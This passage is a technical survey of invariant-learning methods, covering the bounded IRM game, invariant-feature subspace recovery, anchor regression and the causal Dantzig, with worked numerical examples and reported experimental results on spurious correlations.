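Suppose c_1 < c_2. At an equilibrium, t cannot be above c_2, because both environments could then gain by lowering their weights until they reached −w_sup, and t would end up below c_2. It cannot be below c_1 for the same reason. Three cases remain:

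- If t is strictly between c_1 and c_2, environment 1 must be at −w_sup and environment 2 at w_sup, so t = 0. This requires c_1 < 0 < c_2.
- If t = c_1, environment 2 is at w_sup and environment 1 has weight c_1 − w_sup. The bound allows this only if c_1 ≥ 0.
- If t = c_2, environment 1 is at −w_sup and environment 2 has weight c_2 + w_sup, which requires c_2 ≤ 0.

If the coefficients c_1 and c_2 have opposite signs, t is therefore zero. Otherwise, t is the coefficient with the smaller absolute value. Equivalently, t is the median of c_1, c_2 and 0.

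For example, suppose two features are uncorrelated and w_sup = 2. The first has coefficients 0.5 and −0.3 in environments 1 and 2, and the second has 0.5 and 0.3. Both players start from zero, and environment 1's player moves on odd turns.

| Turn | First feature: p_1, p_2 | Sum | Second feature: p_1, p_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5, −0.2 | 0.3 |
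| 3 | 1.3, −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3, −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.7, −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2, −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9, −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2, −2 | 0 | 0.9, −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 2, −2 | 0 | 1.9, −1.6 | 0.3 |
| 17 | 2, −2 | 0 | 2, −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 2, −2 | 0 | 2, −1.7 | 0.3 |

On the first feature, the players reach opposite ends of the range on turn 6, and their values cancel out. On the second, environment 1 reaches its limit on turn 17, and environment 2 can then hold the sum at 0.3. The algorithm stops after two more turns without any change.

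Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions above, these alternating best responses always reach the equilibrium. Each turn is a least-squares problem with bounds on the coefficients, which is convex. The result holds from any starting point, so the convergence guarantee is global in the sense of the first section, although it is for an equilibrium rather than the minimum of an objective.

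Ahuja and colleagues bound the number of convex problems by 2w_sup/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest nonzero gap between a feature's coefficients in the two environments. In the example, w_sup = 2 and Δ_min = 0.2, so the bound is 20, which equals the number of turns. The bound can be off by a few turns. If environment 2 moves first, the last change comes on turn 21. With estimated moments, even a causal feature has slightly different coefficients in the two environments, and a gap of 0.001 would raise the bound to 4,000.

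A smaller w_sup speeds up convergence. With w_sup = 0.5, the smallest value the assumptions allow here, both features settle at the same sums as before on turn 2.

### Which data satisfy the assumptions

The second feature in the example keeps a weight of 0.3 even though its coefficient varies between environments. If the feature is spurious, the game has only reduced the predictor's reliance on it. The game's predictor, (0, 0.3), is also not invariant, because scaling it up to (0, 0.5) would lower the risk in environment 1 but raise it in environment 2. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* proves that an equilibrium of the bounded game is invariant if all the players' weights are strictly inside the bounds. But the linear game fails this condition whenever the least-squares solutions differ, because at least one weight is then at a bound.

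Ahuja and colleagues prove that the game improves on ERM for one class of models. In these models, hidden variables affect both the label and the spurious features, the label affects no feature, and the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other. Except in some borderline cases, the game's predictor with two environments is closer to the causal coefficients than the ERM solution is, for any weighting of the environments. If every spurious coefficient changes sign, the game recovers the causal coefficients exactly.

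This advantage does not always carry over to more than two environments, although an appendix says it does. With an odd number of environments, the equilibrium weight is the median of the coefficients. Suppose a spurious feature has coefficients −0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in three environments. The game gives it a weight of 0.3, while ERM gives it 0.07 if the environments are equally large and the feature's variance is the same in each. With only the first two environments, the game would have given it a weight of zero.

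The condition on correlations is the most restrictive, because it generally fails when a spurious feature is an effect of the label. The label's causes affect the feature through the label, so the feature is usually correlated with them. This happens in both running examples, where E[X1X2] is 10 and 20 in the two environments of Example A, and 1 and 2 in those of Example B. The coefficients of X1 and X2 also both vary, so the condition would require the two features to be uncorrelated.

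The bounded game still has an equilibrium in each example, and we can calculate it. The first least-squares equation is v1 + v2 = 1 in every environment of both examples, and with w_sup = 2, an equilibrium must satisfy it too. Under this constraint, the weight on X2 behaves like the weight on an isolated feature, so its equilibrium value is the smaller of the two coefficients.

| Data | ERM | Equilibrium of the bounded game | Invariant predictor |
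|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (0.06, 0.94) | (0.09, 0.91) | (1, 0) |
| Example B | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) |

In each case, the equilibrium is whichever environment's least-squares solution puts less weight on X2. Starting from zero, best responses reach it after 14 turns in Example B and converge to it in Example A. So the computation works well even in cases the theorem doesn't cover, but the solution is only slightly better than ERM's. By contrast, the global minimum of IRMv1 with a large λ is close to (1, 0) but hard to reach.

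Ahuja and colleagues give one way to relax the condition. If Σ_e is the same in both environments, mirror descent converges to an equilibrium even when the features are correlated. In both examples, Σ_e differs between environments, so this result doesn't apply to them either.

### The experiments of 2020

Ahuja and colleagues tested the game on a two-feature problem much like Example A, with one cause and one effect of the label. The standard deviation of the label noise was 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other. Their theorem does not apply to this experiment because the effect is correlated with the cause.

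| Method | Solution |
|---|---|
| Correct weights | (1, 0) |
| Bounded game, w_sup = 2 | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Bounded game, w_sup = 5 | (0.95, 0.04) |
| IRMv1 | (0.63, 0.44) |
| ERM | (0.34, 0.67) |
| Unbounded game | (0.34, 0.67) |

The unbounded game ended at the ERM solution because the players took small gradient steps instead of exact best responses. Small alternating steps on two risks are roughly equivalent to gradient descent on their sum. Replacing the bound with a penalty on large weights hardly helped, giving (0.33, 0.65) or (0.33, 0.63) depending on the penalty.

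The calculation from Example A explains the bounded game's apparent success here. If Y = X1 + noise of variance n, and X2 = Y + noise of variance 1, least squares gives X2 a weight of n/(n + 1). Pooling the two environments gives n = 2.02 and the solution (0.33, 0.67), which matches the reported ERM result. The less noisy environment alone has n = 0.04 and the solution (0.96, 0.04), which is almost what the game returned. So the game seems to have found the ordinary least squares solution for the less noisy environment. That is useful because no one had to specify which environment that was, but it worked this well only because that environment had almost no label noise. In Example A, where the less noisy environment has n = 10, the same rule gives X2 a weight of 0.91.

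A larger experiment had five causes and five effects. The table gives the squared distance from the correct weights with 1,000 samples. ICP (invariant causal prediction) is an older method that tests which sets of features give regression errors that match across environments.

| What changes between environments | Hidden causes | ERM | IRMv1 | ICP | Bounded game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | No | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
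| Label noise | Yes | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| Noise in the effects | No | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Noise in the effects | Yes | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

The third row resembles Example B in that the label noise is fixed. ICP relies on this assumption and is nearly perfect there. The game's error of 0.43 is unlikely to shrink much with more data. If the ten features behave like five copies of the two-feature problem, regression in the better environment leaves a weight of 0.2 on each effect, and the squared distance is 0.4 even with unlimited data.

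The game did worse than ERM in all four settings with 20 samples and better in all four with 500 or more. Sampling noise may be only part of the reason for the poor results at 20 samples. Training ran for a fixed 200 passes through the data, so small data sets allowed few updates, and the players may not have reached their bounds.

### Later work

Zhang and colleagues tested the neural-network version of the game on Colored MNIST with small batches and measured an average accuracy of 67.7%, against 68.3% for IRMv1. They also object that the game produces an ensemble of predictors, when users may want a single one. The objection doesn't apply in the linear case, because the sum of the predictors is itself a linear predictor.

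*FL Games* (2022) adapts the game to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. It reduces the oscillations by giving the algorithm a memory of past moves, but leaves theoretical analysis of these smoothed best responses to future work. *Federated Learning Games for Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces via Causal Representations* (2023) uses best responses because they are simple, and notes that no algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the general game.

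*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the bounded linear game to explain individual predictions of a black-box model. The method, LINEX, makes small random changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear approximation whose coefficients show how much each feature matters. Each environment is a resample of these perturbed inputs. If a feature's coefficient changes sign between environments, the game sets it to zero. Otherwise, it keeps the smaller value.

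In this application, the condition on correlations is much easier to meet because the method can generate the perturbations with independent Gaussian noise. Dhurandhar and colleagues set the bound to the largest coefficient found in the separate environments, which keeps the number of turns low. With two environments, LINEX took about 2.5 times as long as LIME, the standard method it builds on. It was significantly better than competing methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5. Its clearest gains were in how stable the explanations were between similar inputs.

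## Invariant-feature subspace recovery: finding the features with eigenvectors

The bounded game solves a series of convex problems, but on Examples A and B its answer is only slightly better than ERM's. *Invariant-feature subspace recovery* (ISR) first uses the means or covariances of the features to decide which directions to keep, then fits a predictor on those directions by ordinary ERM. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* to avoid the non-convexity of IRM. It has two versions, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov.

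### Removing the directions in which class means move

ISR assumes the Gaussian model of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, with d_c invariant features z_c and d_s spurious features z_e, whose mean μ_e and variance σ_e² depend on the environment. The learner observes a linear mixture of the two,

x = A·z_c + B·z_e,

where the matrix [A, B] is square and invertible. ISR-Mean then has four steps:

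1. Choose one class and compute its mean m_e in each environment.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C of these means, which is the average of (m_e − m̄)(m_e − m̄)ᵀ over the environments, with m̄ the average of the means.
3. Discard the d_s eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, and stack the remaining d_c as the rows of a matrix P.
4. Fit a logistic regression to Px on the pooled data from all environments and both classes.

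The class mean in environment e is m_e = Aμ_c + Bμ_e. The first term is the same in every environment, so the means differ only in Bμ_e. For a unit vector p, the variance of pᵀm_e across environments is pᵀCp. If the μ_e vary in all d_s dimensions, this variance is zero only when pᵀB = 0, and then pᵀx = pᵀA·z_c, which doesn't depend on the spurious features. There are exactly d_c independent directions with zero variance. Projecting onto them preserves all the information in z_c, because PA is invertible and Px is therefore z_c in different coordinates. The invariant features and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment, so the last step can safely pool the data.

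The method has to analyze one class at a time. The two classes have opposite means in this model, so if they are equally common, the overall mean is zero in every environment and provides no information.

For example, suppose two environments have class means (1, 2) and (1, −1) for two features. The average of the means is (1, 0.5), the deviations from it are (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5), and C = diag(0, 2.25). The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (1, 0), so ISR-Mean keeps the first feature and drops the second. If the first feature has variance 1 within each class and the classes are equally common, the final classifier has log-odds 2x₁ and is right 84% of the time, regardless of the second feature's distribution in a new environment.

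The method also works when the observed coordinates mix the features. Suppose the first coordinate is the sum of the two features and the second coordinate is the second feature. The class means are then (3, 2) and (0, −1), which differ by (3, 3). The direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to this difference, and the first coordinate minus the second is again the invariant feature.

The class means of E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, so ISR-Mean needs d_s + 1 environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the same number for IRM, but ISR-Mean needs no condition on the variances. In the earlier example with two environments and one spurious feature, IRM preferred 3z_c + z_e. ISR-Mean succeeds there because the class means, (1, 2) and (1, 3), differ only in the second feature.

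With fewer environments, ISR-Mean makes the same error as IRM. In the earlier example, the two spurious features have means (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in the other, so the means differ only along z₁ − z₂. ISR-Mean can remove that direction, but it cannot detect that the sum z₁ + z₂ is spurious, because the sum has the same mean in both environments.

### Subtracting one covariance from another

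ISR-Cov finds the same directions from the spread of the features. Write S_e for the covariance matrix of one class in environment e. The first three steps become:

1. Choose two environments with different class covariances S_1 and S_2.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of the difference ΔS = S_1 − S_2.
3. Keep the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value.

The last step is again a logistic regression. In the assumed model, S_e = σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ, so the invariant part cancels in the subtraction:

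ΔS = (σ_1² − σ_2²)BBᵀ.

An eigenvector p with eigenvalue zero must satisfy pᵀB = 0, which is the condition ISR-Mean imposes. For example, if the class covariances are diag(1, 4) and diag(1, 1), their difference is diag(0, 3), and ISR-Cov keeps the first feature.

Two environments are enough for any number of spurious features because, in the model, all their variances change together. If the spurious variance in the z₁ + z₂ example were 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, ΔS would be diag(0, −1, −1), and its two nonzero entries would identify both spurious features.

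The cancellation holds for any covariance matrix of the spurious features, as long as the difference between the matrices in the two environments is invertible. Otherwise, ISR-Cov can keep spurious features. For example, a spurious feature whose class mean moves from 2 to −1 while its variance stays at 1 has eigenvalue zero, so ISR-Cov would keep it. If the two covariances are equal, ΔS is zero and every direction looks invariant.

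### Why the eigenvectors need no search

Minimising pᵀCp over unit vectors is not a convex problem, since the unit sphere is not a convex set. It is still easy, because it has no bad local minima. Its stationary points are the eigenvectors of C. Suppose v is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue λ is above the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, and u is a unit eigenvector for λ_min. Turning v by an angle θ towards u gives the value

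λcos²θ + λ_min·sin²θ,

which is below λ for any small turn. So v is not a local minimum, and only eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalue are. The argument covers ISR-Cov too, because the eigenvalues of ΔS that are smallest in absolute value become the smallest eigenvalues of (ΔS)². Standard routines compute all the eigenvectors to machine precision, in a number of operations that grows like d³, and the user chooses neither a starting point nor a step size.

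Wang, Si and colleagues can guarantee global convergence because the means and covariances are plain averages, the eigenvectors are globally computable, and the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex. Selecting the features therefore has a closed form, and fitting the classifier is a convex problem.

### When the invariant feature shifts as well

Now suppose the covariance difference is diag(2, 1), so the variance of the invariant feature changes by 2 and that of the spurious feature by 1. ISR-Cov keeps the direction with the smaller eigenvalue, so it keeps the spurious feature and discards the invariant one. The computation still finds the exact global solution, but it selects the wrong feature because ISR-Cov relies on the invariant feature's variance staying the same between environments.

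In this case the answer also depends on the units. If we record the spurious feature in units half as large, its values double, its variance quadruples, and the difference becomes diag(2, 4). ISR-Cov then keeps the invariant feature. An eigenvalue of exactly zero stays zero under any change of units, so the units matter only when no eigenvalue is zero, which is always the case with real data.

A feature can be invariant in IRM's sense even if its class mean and variance change between environments. Suppose its mean in the positive class and its variance are both 1 in one environment and both 3 in another. The best logistic coefficient, twice the mean divided by the variance, is 2 in both, so IRM counts the feature as invariant. Chen and colleagues distinguish IRM from a family of methods, which includes ISR, that look for features whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment.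 IRM instead looks for features such that the average label given the features is the same in every environment.

Examples A and B are regressions, so to apply the same steps we condition on a label value y instead of a class. With Gaussian noise, X1 and X2 are independent given Y, and their conditional means and variances are as follows.

| Data | Means given Y = y | Variances given Y | ISR-Mean keeps | ISR-Cov keeps |
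|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, s = 10 | (y/2, y) | (5, 1) | | |
| A, s = 20 | (y/2, y) | (10, 1) | nothing to go on | X2 |
| B, first | (y/2, y) | (1/2, 1) | | |
| B, second | (2y/3, y) | (2/3, 3) | X2 | X1 |

In Example A, the covariance difference has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and it belongs to the spurious feature, X2. The user could not tell from the output that the feature is spurious. X2 is the label plus noise of variance 1 in both environments, so its distribution given the label is fixed. NegDRO relies on X2 for a similar reason. In Example B, the two versions contradict each other, and ISR-Cov picks the right feature only because 1/6 is smaller than 2.

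### Sampling error and the number of directions

With a finite sample, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, and the kept direction is slightly wrong. In the two-feature case, it tilts towards the spurious feature by roughly the sampling error in the off-diagonal entry of ΔS, divided by the gap between the two eigenvalues. Suppose all variances are 1 except the spurious feature's variance in the first environment. If that variance is 4, the gap is 3, and with 100 class examples per environment the typical tilt is 0.22/3, or about 0.07. If it is 1.1, the gap is 0.1 and the sampling error is 0.14, so the direction is close to arbitrary. Reducing the tilt to about 0.14 would then take 10,000 class examples per environment.

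Sampling error in the eigenvalues grows with the number of features. Suppose two environments have identical class distributions, with 100 independent features of variance 1. If each covariance matrix is estimated from 10,000 examples, the eigenvalues of their difference spread between about −0.28 and 0.28, although the true ones are all zero. A real change in variance much smaller than 0.28 would be indistinguishable from this error.

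Wang, Si and colleagues acknowledge the problem that arises when the spurious variances are close together. Their more robust version of ISR-Cov computes the subspace for many pairs of environments and combines the results using the flag mean, a kind of average for subspaces. The averaging has no effect with only two environments, because they form a single pair.

With fewer examples than features, the estimate produces false zero eigenvalues. A covariance matrix computed from 64 examples has at most 63 non-zero eigenvalues, so the difference of two such matrices over 512 features has at least 386 zero eigenvalues, whatever the data. ISR uses the whole training set, so this problem arises only on small data sets, but it arises at every step in methods that estimate covariances during neural-network training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses one such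 method, common principal component analysis, which assumes that the covariances of all environments have the same eigenvectors but different eigenvalues. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that small batches recover only part of the shared subspace. It learns the directions by optimisation instead of estimating covariances, which reintroduces an iterative search.

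The user must also supply d_s, the number of directions to remove. With exact moments, it can be found by counting the zero eigenvalues. On real data, Wang, Si and colleagues tuned d_s for ISR-Cov. For ISR-Mean they set it to 1, because they had two environments and two means differ in only one direction. They also had to reduce the network's features (2,048 of them for one network) with ordinary principal component analysis first, and they shrank the features along the spurious directions instead of removing them entirely.

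The original ISR-Mean may also discard invariant features when there are too few environments. More than d_c eigenvalues are then zero, so keeping the d_c eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues means choosing arbitrarily among those with eigenvalue zero. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends the method by removing only the directions in which the means visibly vary. This keeps all the invariant features, along with some spurious ones.

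Chen and colleagues developed a covariance method much like ISR-Cov at about the same time, but they call it "extremely brittle and reliant on the data model" and say that it cannot be extended to other settings. They prefer iterative feature matching, which in each round takes a new group of environments and finds the largest set of directions along which the class covariances agree. A coincidental match in one group is unlikely to recur in the next. But finding directions along which several covariances agree at once requires solving a system of quadratic equations, which a single eigenvector computation cannot do.

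### More classes, and regression

The original ISR-Mean uses one class and ignores the rest, as *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification* notes. In a model where the two classes have opposite means, the second class would add nothing, since its means move by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues drop that symmetry and let each of k classes have its own means. Their algorithm, ISR-Multiclass, finds the E − 1 directions of variation for each class, stacks them all into one matrix, and uses a singular value decomposition to extract the subspace they span together. This subspace can have up to k(E − 1) dimensions, so

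E ≥ d_s/k + 1

environments can be enough. For five spurious features and five classes, that is two environments instead of six.

The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one it states, which is that the spurious means, taken over all classes and environments, span all d_s dimensions. The algorithm uses only the differences between environments, and these can span fewer dimensions. Let the spurious means of the first class be (1, 0) and (2, 0) in two environments, and those of the second class (0, 1) and (1, 1). The four means span the plane, but both classes shift by (1, 0) between environments, so the algorithm finds only one of the two directions that the theorem guarantees. This could easily happen in practice. For example, a scanner that brightens every image shifts all classes in the same way, so extra classes do not make up for missing environments.

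ISR-Regression handles a continuous label by applying the steps of ISR-Mean to the overall mean of the features in each environment. It needs d_s + 1 environments. Across these environments, the means of the invariant features must stay fixed and the means of the spurious features must vary. In Examples A and B every mean is zero, so the means give ISR-Regression no information.

The model behind it is also an odd test of invariant learning. The label is a noiseless linear function of the invariant features, and so are the spurious features within each environment. The invariant predictor therefore has zero error, so it already minimizes the ERM objective. For example, suppose y = z_c, and z_e equals z_c in one environment and 2z_c in the other. A predictor a·z_c + b·z_e has zero error only if a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, which forces b = 0. If there are no more spurious features than invariant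 ones, as the paper assumes, and the two environments' linear functions differ in every spurious direction, plain least squares needs only two environments, while ISR-Regression needs d_s + 1.

### Tests on synthetic data

Wang, Si and colleagues tested ISR on the classification problems of Aubin and colleagues, using five invariant and five spurious features and two to ten environments with 10,000 examples each. As before, the spurious features carry no information at test time. They averaged each result over 50 random seeds.

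One problem imitates images of cows and camels. The background features are a hundred times larger than the animal features, and the background agrees with the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the first three environments. With these three environments, Aubin and colleagues had measured error rates of 0.40 to 0.47 for ERM and 0.42 to 0.50 for IRMv1, although zero error was possible. Both versions of ISR matched the oracle with a small number of environments. The problem's design helps them because all five background features switch together between grass and sand. The class means therefore move along a single line, and two environments are enough to find it.

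The other problem is harder because the five spurious features have a new random mean in every environment. ISR-Mean matched the oracle from six environments on, as the theorem predicts. IRMv1 had an error of 0.48 or 0.49 with three environments. According to Aubin and colleagues, IRMv1 also approaches the best possible error at around six environments, while Wang, Si and colleagues report that it needs more environments than ISR-Mean. So ISR-Mean's practical advantage over IRMv1 on this problem is smaller than the difference in their guarantees might suggest.

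The spurious variance in that problem is the same in every environment, so ISR-Cov has no difference in variance to use. To satisfy ISR-Cov's assumption, Wang, Si and colleagues made a variant in which the standard deviation varies between 0.1 and 0.3. On this variant, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two environments, and the other methods did about as well as before. This result confirms the theorem but is little evidence of how often real data would satisfy the assumption. Randomly rotating the features did not hurt either version of ISR, as expected, because the eigenvectors rotate with the data.

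The extensions also behaved as predicted. In the experiments of Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, with five spurious features, ISR-Multiclass reached the best error with three environments when there were three classes, and with two environments when there were more than five classes. ISR-Regression roughly matched the oracle with d_s + 1 or more environments, and had lower errors than ERM and IRMv1 with fewer. Since least squares on unlimited data would solve this regression exactly, ERM's errors must come from how it was trained. The experiments used spurious features on a scale fifty times that of the invariant ones, to make the invariant features harder to learn under regularisation.

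### A final step for trained networks

Photographs and sentences are not linear mixtures of Gaussian features, so Wang, Si and colleagues applied ISR to the features computed by a trained neural network and replaced only its last layer. They used three data sets:

- Waterbirds: pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
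- CelebA: photographs of celebrities, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Hair colour correlates with gender, and blond men are the smallest group.
- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one contradicts the other, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" correlate with contradiction.

The spurious attribute (the background, the gender or the presence of a negation word) serves as the environment. This helps the method much more than data from several hospitals would. For Waterbirds, the difference between a class's means in the two environments points from one background to the other, so ISR-Mean removes the direction that someone has already labelled.

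The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst group, where a group is a combination of class and environment. Reweighting gives rare groups more weight in training, and GroupDRO focuses on the group with the highest current loss.

| Data set | Network trained with | Original | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
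| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

ISR raises worst-group accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The gains are large for networks trained with ERM and mostly small for the others. For networks trained with GroupDRO, the changes on Waterbirds and MultiNLI are within one standard deviation. Average accuracy usually stays about the same, but for the ERM network on CelebA, ISR-Cov lowers it from 95.1% to 90.1%.

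ERM followed by ISR never beats plain GroupDRO, which uses the same environment labels during training, and it beats plain reweighting on only one of the three data sets, MultiNLI. ISR is attractive in practice because it takes little compute and doesn't require retraining the network. It also works with fewer labels. When Wang, Si and colleagues kept the environment labels of a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images, which would include only five or six waterbirds on land, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% on the ERM networks, though they reused the settings from the experiment with all the labels.

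Whether ISR-Mean or ISR-Cov works better depends on the features. ISR-Cov did better with features from the networks trained with ERM, but ISR-Mean did better with features from CLIP, a vision model pretrained on images and captions. An ordinary linear classifier on the CLIP features had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0% on Waterbirds, which ISR-Mean raised to 71.8% and ISR-Cov to 55.8%.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues ran similar tests for the extensions. In a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, ISR-Multiclass raised the average accuracy of an ERM network from 58.2% to 78.5%, and that of an IRM network from 73.9% to 82.0%. A network trained without the misleading colours reaches 99.0%, so most of the remaining error has little to do with the starting network. The regression results were weaker. ISR-Regression reduced an ERM network's error in predicting the rotation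 of coloured pictures of clothing from 0.262 to 0.247, compared with 0.112 for the oracle. For predicting law students' undergraduate grades, it raised the share of variance explained from 0.224 to 0.239, compared with 0.321 for the oracle.

The guarantee covers little of this, because training the network is still a non-convex problem and the theorem applies only if the network's features are a linear mixture of the assumed kind. If a feature responds to a combination of bird and background, removing one direction cannot separate the two.

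Higher worst-group accuracy also does not prove that the spurious features are gone. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) raises this doubt about deep feature reweighting, a related method that also retrains only the last layer. On Waterbirds, that method increased accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. On pictures of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear next to some benign lesions, it increased accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but significantly reduced accuracy for benign lesions without a patch. The study did not test ISR, but the doubt applies to any method that leaves the network's features unchanged.

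## Anchor regression, the causal Dantzig and DRIG: linear equations from shifted moments

ISR uses shifts in the features' means or covariances to decide which directions to discard. Three methods from statistics put these shifts directly into linear equations for the coefficients, so the user doesn't have to choose how many directions to remove. Anchor regression uses shifts in means, and the causal Dantzig uses shifts in second moments. DRIG covers the range between the causal Dantzig and ordinary least squares. All three have closed forms. The causal Dantzig and DRIG give coefficients at or near (1, 0) on Example B, but they rely on the spurious feature on Example A.

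### Penalising the mean residuals

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from an *anchor*, an observed variable A that comes from outside the system. It may shift the features, the label or hidden variables, but none of them affects it. The environment label is a natural choice. Assume that every variable has mean zero overall, and write P_A for the best linear prediction from A. Anchor regression splits the residual Y − vᵀX into the part that A predicts and the remainder, and minimises

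E[((Y − vᵀX) − P_A(Y − vᵀX))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − vᵀX))²].

The two parts are uncorrelated, so at γ = 1 their sum is the ordinary squared error and the method is least squares. At γ = 0 the method ignores the variation that A explains. As γ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects. Instrumental variables regression needs an outside variable that influences the label only through the features, which anchor regression does not require.

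If A is the environment label, P_A replaces each residual with the average residual in its environment. The objective is then the variance of the residuals within each environment, averaged over environments, plus γ times the average over environments of the squared mean residual.

Minimising the objective above takes one ordinary regression on altered data. The alteration shifts each example's features and label by √γ − 1 times their environment means. Each new residual is the original residual's deviation from its environment mean plus √γ times that mean, and the average square of the new residuals is the objective. The problem is therefore convex for every γ ≥ 0. The alteration rescales the environment means but leaves the covariances within environments unchanged, whereas whitening, discussed in the next section, changes those covariances.

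The choice of γ sets how large a shift the predictor can withstand. In a linear causal model, every variable is a linear function of the noise terms and of any shifts added to them. The residual of a predictor v in a new environment is therefore wᵀ(ε + δ), where ε is the noise, δ is the new shift, and w depends only on v and the model. Its risk is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀδ)². Let Q be the second-moment matrix of the shifts that the anchor produces in training. The penalised term in the objective equals γ·wᵀQw, which is the largest value of (wᵀδ)² over all shifts that satisfy

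δδᵀ ⪯ γQ,

meaning that γQ − δδᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. So the objective is exactly the worst-case risk over this set of shifts. It contains shifts in the directions in which the anchor already moves the data, up to √γ times the size seen in training.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with one feature and a hidden variable H. The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise, with all variances equal to 1. The objective works out to

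(3 − v)² + (1 + γ)(1 − v)² + 1,

which has its minimum at v = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). If a new environment shifts X by a fixed amount t, the risk is the same expression with t² in place of γ.

| Method | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's variation removed (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
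| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The true causal coefficient is 1. Its risk is the same for every shift, but it beats anchor regression with γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the new environment shifts the hidden variable instead of X, and the causal coefficient does worse than the other three methods at every shift size.

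When the anchors are environment labels, anchor regression detects only shifts in means, and the means of m environments differ in at most m − 1 directions. In Examples A and B, every mean is zero, so the mean residual is zero for every predictor. Anchor regression therefore gives the pooled least-squares coefficients for every γ, which are (0.06, 0.94) in Example A and (0.67, 0.33) in Example B.

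Two recent papers extend anchor regression. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) introduces anchor boosting, which replaces the linear predictor with gradient-boosted decision trees, and applies it to intensive-care data. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) adapts the method to rare shifts.

### Subtracting one regression from another

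The causal Dantzig works with second moments, so it can use Examples A and B. *Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) makes much the same assumptions as NegDRO. The label follows Y = βᵀX + ε, with the same β in every environment. The environments differ only through random shifts that are added to the features and are uncorrelated with ε.

Hidden common causes, or features that are effects of the label, make the features correlated with the label noise ε, which biases ordinary regression. But the shifts are uncorrelated with ε, so they leave this correlation unchanged, and E_e[Xε] is the same vector c in every environment. In terms of the moments,

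u_e − Σ_e β = E_e[X(Y − βᵀX)] = E_e[Xε] = c.

Nobody knows c, but subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for another removes it:

(Σ_1 − Σ_2)β = u_1 − u_2.

This is the least-squares system with differences of moments in place of the moments. If Σ_1 − Σ_2 is invertible, it has exactly one solution.

In Example B, subtracting the first environment from the second gives

v1 + v2 = 1

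v1 + 3v2 = 1,

so the solution is (1, 0). The assumption holds there because the label noise is uncorrelated with X1 and has covariance 1 with X2 in both environments.

In Example A, the same subtraction gives

10v1 + 10v2 = 10

10v1 + 20v2 = 20,

and the solution is (0, 1), the spurious feature alone. X2 contains the label noise, so its covariance with that noise is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the assumption fails for the correct predictor. It holds for (0, 1), whose residual is minus the noise in X2. That noise has covariance 0 with X1 and 1 with X2 in both environments.

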